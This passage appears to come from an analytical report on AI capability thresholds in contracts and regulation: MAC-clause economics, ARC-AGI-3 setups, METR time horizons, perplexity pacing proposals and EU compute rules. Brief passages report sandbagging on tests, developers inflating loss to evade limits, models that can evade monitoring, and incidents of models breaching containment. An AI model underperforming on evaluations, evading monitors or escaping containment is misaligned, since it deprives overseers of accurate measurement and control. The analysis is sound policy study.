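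The people negotiating may have their own reasons to leave the clause vague. Investment bankers are often paid only if the parties sign, so they have little interest in a long argument about how the deal might fail. A lawyer who departs from standard wording must explain the change to everyone, and the client may never notice the benefit. A seller who proposes an exact list of disasters may also worry the buyer. Choi and Triantis point out a weakness in this last explanation: the same parties bargain openly over termination fees, down to the dollar, and those fees matter only if the deal fails.

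Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, turns several of these considerations into questions for a drafter. He recommends a vague term if a precise one would reveal confidential information. He also favours vague wording if a precise term would leave gaps or be easy to circumvent, but suggests adding precise illustrations where other considerations favour precision. Such illustrations would suit a capability threshold, because an example can guide a judge without excluding all capabilities that differ from it.

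### Making a weak claim expensive

Choi and Triantis argue that a vague clause can work better than a number because it is expensive to litigate. In their main example, a company is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller if it stays healthy, but half as much to each if it suffers a shock. The seller can prevent the shock by spending $40 million on things that are hard to prove in court, such as staff morale and customer relations. The contract has to give the seller a reason to spend the money, because doing so leaves a net value of $60 million (100 − 40) instead of $50 million.

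If the buyer must pay whatever happens, the seller has no reason to protect the business. The buyer foresees this and offers only $50 million.

Now suppose the buyer can leave if a number that costs nothing to verify, such as quarterly earnings, falls below a set level. The number reflects the company's true condition 75 percent of the time. A seller who neglects the business will usually have to cut the price to $50 million, but a quarter of the time the number will look fine and the buyer must pay the full $100 million. Neglect earns the seller $62.5 million on average (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100) and careful management earns $60 million, so the seller neglects the business. The buyer again foresees this and will not agree to pay $100 million.

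With a vague MAC clause, the court is right only 60 percent of the time, and a lawsuit costs each side $25 million. A seller who has neglected the business might sue to force the buyer to pay $100 million for assets now worth $40 million to the seller. Winning would gain the seller $60 million, and the chance of winning is 40 percent, so the lawsuit is worth $24 million on average, which is less than it costs. The seller therefore doesn't sue and accepts a reduced price of $50 million. Careful management would have earned $60 million, so the vague clause gives the seller a reason to protect the business without anyone going to court.

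The same reasoning applies before signing. Accepting a vague clause is a sign of quality because only a seller who expects the company to stay healthy can do so comfortably. In another of Choi and Triantis's examples, buyers accept four-fifths of good sellers' high-priced offers when the contract uses a numerical test, and all of them when it uses a vague clause.

A vague clause can also help the parties renegotiate. If only the seller knows whether a shock has done lasting damage, the buyer can infer from the seller's willingness to pay for a lawsuit that the business is probably sound, and the two can settle. The advantage here is small, because the expected loss from mistakes and legal costs is $11.3 million with the vague clause and $11.9 million with the numerical one. The advantage would disappear if lawsuits cost much more.

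### Does the theory describe real deals?

Some evidence supports this. Sophisticated companies keep using vague clauses despite years of advice to stop, and disputes about them often end with the parties renegotiating the deal. After Accredited Home Lenders disclosed in 2007 that it might not survive, its buyer invoked the clause, and the parties cut the price from about $400 million to $295 million. The same year, the prospective buyers of the audio company Harman claimed a material adverse change, dropped the $8 billion purchase, and bought $400 million of Harman's convertible debt instead.

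A simpler theory fits these outcomes equally well. The law professor Steven Davidoff argued that both sides like vague clauses because they provide bargaining leverage. Choi and Triantis object that leverage is zero-sum, so the parties cannot both expect to gain it. The criticism is fair, but people do sign contracts when each is too optimistic about the outcome of a future dispute. Choi and Triantis set out to show that vagueness could serve these purposes, and did not test how often it does.

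The cost of suing also has to be in the right proportion to the stakes. In the main example, the weak claim is worth only $1 million less than it costs to bring, so a slightly cheaper lawsuit would not deter it. If the buyer falsely claimed a MAC, an honest seller would have a 60 percent chance of gaining $20 million. That chance is worth $12 million, less than a lawsuit would cost, so the honest seller would not sue. The example avoids this problem because the seller has all the bargaining power and the buyer gains nothing by walking away. For cases where those conditions don't hold, Choi and Triantis suggest a termination fee of $60 million, which makes an honest claim worth $36 million and a weak one $24 million. A lawsuit costing $25 million would then deter only the weak claim.

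In large mergers, legal bills look too small relative to the stakes to deter a seller from going to court. If a seller stands to lose $3 billion when the buyer leaves, even a 40 percent chance of winning is worth $1.2 billion, far more than any legal bill. Termination fees reduce the stakes, and litigation also distracts managers and damages reputations, but these effects would have to be very large to close the gap. Before *Akorn*, a struggling seller also had reason to think its chances in Delaware were much better than 40 percent, because no buyer had ever won such a case there. Slack and Glasser (2018), in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, expected the decision to give buyers more leverage over price. If they were right, it also made the threat that Choi and Triantis rely on more believable.

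### What carries over to AI thresholds

The duration requirement would improve many AI clauses. A model that completes a difficult project once may have succeeded by luck or with unusual help from the people running the test. A clause could apply only once the model has performed at that level over several months of ordinary use. This suits licensing or pricing terms better than safety rules, since a model that can attack a hospital's network needs safeguards the first time it succeeds.

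Peer comparison and carve-outs for industry-wide change suit contracts about a supplier's advantage over its rivals. Suppose a customer agrees to pay more if its supplier's system becomes "materially more capable". Over a year, the share of the customer's tasks that the system completes rises from 40 to 60 percent, while the share for rival systems at the old price rises from 38 to 59 percent. The customer would hardly expect to pay extra for progress it could have bought from a rival at the old price. *Bardy* shows that the contract should name the rivals. The same carve-out would defeat the purpose of a safety threshold, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous when every developer's model has it.

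Putting the burden of proof on the party that invokes the change also makes sense in a commercial contract, because it protects the other party from one looking for an excuse to back out. Under Hexion's rule, OpenAI would have had to prove that it had achieved AGI to end its obligations to Microsoft, unless the court read the 2019 clause as leaving the decision to OpenAI's board.

The screening argument doesn't apply well to that contract. In a merger, the seller knows most about the business and must pay for a lawsuit to enforce the deal, so its decision to sue reveals something about the business. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI knew most about its models, but Microsoft would have had to sue if it disputed a determination, so its decision to sue would have revealed little about what the models could do. A drafter who wanted the screening effect would make the better-informed party pay to invoke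 the threshold, for example by charging OpenAI a large fee for any declaration that the panel rejected.

The greatest difference is in the evidence. Laster could compare Akorn's results with those of a year earlier because accountants had prepared both under the same rules. He could judge whether $900 million was material because the parties had just agreed what the whole company was worth. AI tests and their setups change too often for such comparisons, as they did with Astra, and there is no agreed total for calculating that a gain in capability is, say, 21 percent.

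Judges could also draw on earlier cases. "Material" was nearly as vague in 2001 as "outperforms humans" is now, and it became reasonably predictable only through *IBP*, *Hexion* and *Akorn*. The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Giacomo Ponzetto see a benefit in vague clauses because disputes about them produce precedents that later parties can use (Improbable Research, *‘Optimally Vague’ contracts and their benefits to society*, 2018). The first companies to litigate an AI threshold would bear the cost of creating those precedents. If they sent the dispute to a confidential panel instead, later companies could not learn from it.

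## Test scores, profits and perplexity as stand-ins for capability

Judges in merger cases can compare this year's audited earnings with last year's. Drafters who want an AI threshold to be as easy to apply usually look for a proxy, such as a test score, the length of the tasks a model can finish, its profits, or its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. Proxies are quick and cheap to check. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests for AI, published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of each test run between about $17,000 and $50,000, far less than a commercial trial. With a number, both sides can also see a threshold coming and plan for it, but they lose much of this benefit if they don't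 write down how to obtain the number.

### Has a model "scored 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3"?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with ARC Prize's standard setup. If OpenAI had licensed its technology to another company until one of OpenAI's models "scores 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3", the two companies could disagree about whether the license had ended, because that wording doesn't specify a setup.

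Both setups use the same model but differ in what it can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI would argue that 100 percent is a score on ARC-AGI-3, that ARC Prize verified it, and that customers can use the same memory features. It could also point to ARC Prize's results page, which lists the score as 100 percent without naming the setup. The licensee would reply that a test score means one obtained under the test-maker's ordinary conditions. ARC Prize took that position in July, after OpenAI ran its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol with the memory features and claimed to have beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the official setup. As The Decoder reported, ARC Prize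 answered that its official scores exclude such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

The date of the contract might decide the case. In September ARC Prize announced that it would report both setups from then on, each clearly labelled. In a contract signed before September, "ARC-AGI-3" most naturally means the standard setup, and 70.3 percent is not enough. In a later contract, the term could cover either setup because both scores are official, so OpenAI would have the better argument. OpenAI could still lose if the contract's purpose was to compare it with its rivals, because that comparison requires a setup that treats every company's model alike.

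The clause leaves out at least six terms, including the setup. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one, and ARC Prize's detailed results for that model show how much the other missing terms can matter.

| Missing term | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Setup | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on one and 100 percent on the other |
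| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent was the best of six adapted results, and the lowest was 96.7 percent |
| Compute budget | On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort |
| Task set | Anyone can practise on the public games, but not on the games ARC Prize holds back |
| Model version | ARC Prize's results page gives one score for a GPT-6.2 family that includes both Astra and Sol |
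| Tester | OpenAI and ARC Prize each tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different scores |

Writing "on the standard setup" would not fully solve the problem, because the standard changes. According to ARC Prize posts collected in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation had a $10,000 testing limit around the start of June. It then announced a cap on the cost of each game and reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. All of GPT-6 Astra's September runs would have exceeded the old limit. A drafter therefore has to name a dated version of the test software or accept whatever version the tester uses on the day.

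### When a fixed score expires

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 percent, and a 90 percent threshold would have seemed remote. The record was only 1.5 percent around 1 June. ARC Prize lists scores of 7.78 percent for a model dated 9 July, 30.16 percent for one dated 24 July and 99.95 percent for one dated 2 September. The change of setup explains part of the last jump, but even on the standard setup, OpenAI's models went from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in eight weeks.

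Scores on paid work have risen similarly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 and reported that the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A customer who signed a five-year contract in October 2025, with a fee that doubled at a score of 25 percent, would have been paying double within about thirteen months, though it might have expected to pay the ordinary fee for years.

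If the customer was happy to pay more for a system that could complete a quarter of such projects, the clause worked, only sooner than expected. It failed if the parties wanted a distant event, such as the arrival of AGI, and chose 25 percent because it looked far away. ARC Prize had warned from the start that a top score on its test would not prove AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and concludes that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

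Drafters can also set a required score higher than any model can legitimately reach. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was for years one of the most widely quoted AI benchmarks. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent unless it has learned the wrong answers. A bonus payable at 95 percent would go only to a supplier whose model had learned those answers. AI companies have also stopped reporting MMLU scores, so parties who relied on published results would have nothing to consult.

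### Task length

METR's time horizon expresses capability as a length of time, which makes it easier to understand than a test score. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of its tasks. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

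A contract that uses a time horizon has to specify the success rate. The chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t is modeled as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = k × log₂(H ÷ t), where H is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented k of 0.7, an 80 percent success rate gives an H ÷ t of about 4, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about two hours.

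The term "time horizon" is also easy to misread. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers stresses that it refers to the human labour a task would take, not how long an AI system can work independently. A model might finish a task that takes a human eight hours in twenty minutes, so a clause about a system that "can work alone for eight hours" would need a different test.

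Analysts can also get different horizons from the same test results. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, apart from sampling error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent by accounting for people who tried a task and failed. A reported horizon of 12 hours could therefore become as low as 7.8 hours or as high as 17.6, so the choice of statistical method would determine whether the model crossed a 10-hour threshold.

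A relative trigger, such as a tenfold increase in the horizon, would rest on a steadier measurement, since the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. But a tenfold increase means different things depending on the starting horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

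METR also keeps running out of hard tasks. By February 2026 it considered its enlarged set nearly saturated, and it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A contract signed in 2025 with a 40-hour threshold would have had no reliable test when models approached it.

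Test tasks also tend to be tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. The projections came from a general capability index, so the comparison does not show that METR's direct measurements are wrong by the same factor. But METR's own update supports the general point. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

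### Combined indices, paid work and profit

A combined index can stay useful longer than any single test. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index using item response theory, which examiners developed for testing people. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model that passes hard tests therefore ranks above one that passes only easy ones, even if the two took different tests.

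The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so a contract must name the publisher, the version and the date. Epoch AI described leading models as gaining about 0.6 units a year in one account of its method, but a later table lists Gemini 3 Pro at about 154. Anthropic has built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and a reference page titled *Epoch AI* notes that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Because the method estimates everything together, adding a benchmark can also change the score of an unchanged model, so a statistical update could end a licence that depended on an index score of 170.

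Paid-work tests come closer to what a commercial customer cares about. The drafters have to specify the list of projects, the evaluators, the human work used for comparison, and the time and money the agent may spend. Even then, freelance projects usually have a clear brief and end in a finished product, while much of an employee's job is working out what needs doing. The evaluators must still decide whether the AI's work is "at least as good" as a professional's, a standard that is as vague as "outperforms humans" but much easier to apply to one floor plan than to an economy.

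Accountants already check profit and revenue, which is a great advantage. The contract must still identify the products, the accounting rules and the period, and whether forecasts count, which was a weakness of the $100 billion test that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted in 2023. Revenue already received is safer than a forecast, but it depends on prices. A supplier that completes a million tasks a month at $10 each earns $10 million. If a rival then forces it to halve its price and it completes 1.5 million tasks, it earns $7.5 million for 50 percent more work. Revenue also misses systems that a developer keeps for itself. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lowest published loss, a measure closely related to perplexity, comes from a model it uses internally and does not sell.

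### How people and models change the score

All of these measures are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure that tracks something well to stop tracking it once people have a reason to influence the measure. Examples include Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, who is paid by pupils' test scores, and a supplier that trains its system on problems like those in a benchmark.

Answers can also leak without anyone intending to cheat, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, including posts where people share test questions and discuss solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize therefore reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published. This makes it harder to train for the test, but the parties to a dispute may then be unable to inspect the questions used to decide it. Using many different tests also helps. Gary Marcus and Miles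 Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. It is harder to train a model to meet that standard than to raise a single score.

When a high score would hurt a developer, the developer has an incentive to lower it and may not even need to alter the model. A tester who chose low reasoning effort on the standard setup would have reported 17.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, instead of 62.7 percent. More effort does not reliably raise the score. Astra scored 35.2 percent with no extra reasoning, twice its result at low effort. A clause aimed at dangerous capabilities should therefore count the best result across a stated range of settings, because no single setting can be relied on to produce the highest score.

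A developer could train a model to fail certain questions, or a model could underperform without being told to when it detects a test. Researchers call this sandbagging. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low ability, although a high score on unseen questions is hard to fake. Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model further on similar tasks, but this requires much deeper access than a public interface provides.

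*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises company thresholds as weakly connected to evidence. Instead of relying on benchmarks alone, it proposes using Bayesian networks, which combine test results with information about attackers and defences to estimate risk. This would better reflect the harm that a safety threshold aims to prevent. In a contract dispute, though, each side could contest every probability in the network, and the parties would lose much of the speed and predictability that made a proxy attractive.

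### What perplexity measures

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity converts the average loss over a whole text into a single number:

Perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

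Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. An average loss of 1.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of e^1.5, or 4.48, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. If the average loss falls to 1.4 nats, perplexity falls to 4.06. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a perplexity limit is a minimum that a developer's model may not go below.

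An average loss of 1.5 gives a perplexity of 4.48 if the loss is in nats, but only 2^1.5, or 2.83, if it is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,500 nats on the same passage. One model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its average loss is 1.5 and its perplexity is 4.48. The other divides it into 800 tokens, so its average loss is 1.875 and its perplexity is 6.52, even though both models predicted the passage equally well. Drafters can remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

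They must also choose which text to test the model on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own codebase and keeps that sample out of training. Computer code is usually more predictable than conversation or poetry, and a model can improve faster on one kind of text than on another. Anthropic uses different data and different units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' published curves.

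### The pacing proposals of late 2026

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI progress draws on models' improving ability to predict text, and published OpenAI's figures. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

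Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded on the idea by proposing evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each step. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

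Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but objected that loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

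Outsiders cannot check the internal index, but OpenAI's figures are consistent with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that these figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, describes loss as giving "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This suggests that very low perplexity can be enough to trigger safeguards, but that a developer should not escape them merely because its model's perplexity is high.

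Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. It would be harder to spot a developer adding 10 nats of loss to just 10 tokens in every 1,000, which would raise the average by 0.1. A model with a true loss of 1.4 would then appear to have a loss of 1.5, and would comply with a limit that forbids losses below 1.45.

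Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They consider a concrete number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and expect competent auditors to catch the crudest tricks by reading the training code and data. They find cases without an obvious trick harder. For example, a developer might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, for good technical reasons, and the old measure would no longer fit. They want a third party to adjudicate such questions, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for.

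Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit based on a badly chosen proxy could therefore make the permitted models more dangerous.

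Perplexity limits can expire quickly too. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would have lasted four and a half years at the old rate, but lasts less than eight months at the new one.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that monitoring and AI's share of research work deserve as much attention as the usual performance measures. Kaplan also wants external auditors inside the companies, because outsiders may not be able to use the most capable models.

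In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would need a measure such as test scores or perplexity to define "much stronger", and the choice of baseline could matter as much as the choice of test. On Anthropic's internal index, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140. If a wait began whenever a model scored at least eight points above its predecessor, neither new version would have triggered one, even though the total gain was ten points. If each model were instead compared with the best one from a year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have triggered a wait. A rule based only on perplexity would not have triggered a wait for any of the three, because their losses were nearly identical.

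## Numerical thresholds in regulation and how they are challenged

Legislators who want a numerical threshold usually choose training compute, which developers can estimate before training begins, when there is no model to test. Because the threshold determines which companies must follow the rules, a company near it has a reason to dispute the compute count, argue that the threshold misclassifies its product, or build something that falls just below it.

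### Estimating training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. Training compute is a running total of these operations, like the distance on a car's odometer, whereas chip makers quote operations per second, which is a speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common approximation for large language models:

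Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in a model. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations to train. That is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

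A developer can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks.

The formula can overstate training compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. The correct count is 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, because only the parameters in use require computation.

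DeepSeek then turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, with comparatively little extra training, and in early 2025 reported results similar to those of OpenAI's o1. So a model could come close to the leading models of its time with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Regulators can include this later training in the total, but an operation at this stage may add far more capability than one during initial training. The total excludes inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort more than tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its training compute.

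### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission reads this as a moving standard and expects it to rise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard but sets a maximum gap, defining frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best.

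Few developers could apply the Act's definition on their own, so the Act adds a rebuttable presumption. It treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as having high-impact capabilities unless someone shows that the model lacks them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before starting.

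A developer can try to rebut the presumption in its notification by showing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model could submit test results showing that it is much weaker than the leading models. According to the European Commission, the developer has to supply the evidence, and the Commission considers both the model's abilities and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not justify an exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The developer must comply with the extra duties while it waits for an answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and give it access to the file.

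As the leading models improve, a model just above the 10²⁵ threshold falls further behind them, and its developer's rebuttal gets stronger. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission had not done so by the summer of 2026, and the EU's July amendments to the Act did not change the figure, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

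The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, data, compute, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

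Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its first cases concern conduct rather than compute. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models breached containment, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That source does not mention the designation of any model.

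Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so it could argue that the duties cover incidents before release if the developer later sells the model. Recalculating training compute would not settle that argument for either company.

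### What goes into the total

The Act's preamble mentions computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment, including computation used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model produces). The Commission's guidelines give more detailed rules on this.

| Computation | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
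| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Failed experiments that taught only the researchers | No |
| Training a larger model that then teaches the new one | No |

The last exclusion gives developers a way to avoid the threshold. A developer could spend 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model that it never sells, then use it to teach a smaller one that it does sell. If the teaching and the smaller model's own training take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the smaller model is below the threshold, though it may have most of the larger model's abilities. The Commission would respond by designating the smaller model, which would require it to argue about capability.

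The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot know or estimate that figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations instead. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that knew this could use up to 3 × 10²⁵ without becoming responsible as a provider, while one that could not know or estimate it could use only about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Companies that modify models therefore have good reason to ask how much compute the original took.

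### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large frontier developers must follow a published safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two thresholds, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

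Both states use the numbers as definitions. A Californian developer cannot avoid coverage by proving that its 1.1 × 10²⁶ model is mediocre, and the Attorney General cannot apply the law to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. This makes coverage much easier to litigate than under the EU Act, but more models near the threshold are wrongly covered or excluded. The revenue limit has a similar weakness. A start-up with billions in investment and $300 million in sales has no statutory duty to follow a framework, even if its model is as capable as OpenAI's. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

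### How EU courts have treated similar numbers

No EU court has ruled on the 10²⁵ presumption, but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, has decided several disputes about thresholds for online platforms. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In 2023 the Commission designated Zalando, a German fashion retailer, as one of them.

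Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, but only the outside sellers' part of the business counts as a platform. Zalando claimed that this part had about 30 million users, based on the outside sellers' share of sales by value. In September 2025 the court upheld the Commission's count of more than 83 million. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission could treat all of Zalando's customers as platform users because the company could not separate those who had seen outside sellers' offers from those who had not. If a developer keeps poor records of which experiments contributed to a model, a regulator could use the same reasoning to count the compute from all of them.

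Zalando also complained that the law gave no clear method of counting users. The Commission could have set one through a delegated act, a formal rule that the EU's Parliament and governments can block, but had not done so by March 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The judges rejected Zalando's argument. Courthouse News reports that they accepted some uncertainty in a term that had to suit everything from social networks to shops, and thought a simple user threshold was reasonable given the risks of very large platforms. Zalando said it would appeal.

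*ByteDance v Commission* (2024) concerned a presumption much like the one for AI models. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards competitors, if it exceeds certain limits on size and users. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was worth more than the €75 billion limit, and TikTok had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ByteDance argued that most of its value came from its Chinese business and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies like Meta. The General Court rejected these arguments, partly because ByteDance's worldwide value showed that it had the money to compete and because TikTok had grown very quickly in Europe. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

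But companies can rebut the gatekeeper presumption. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services, although all three exceeded the limits.

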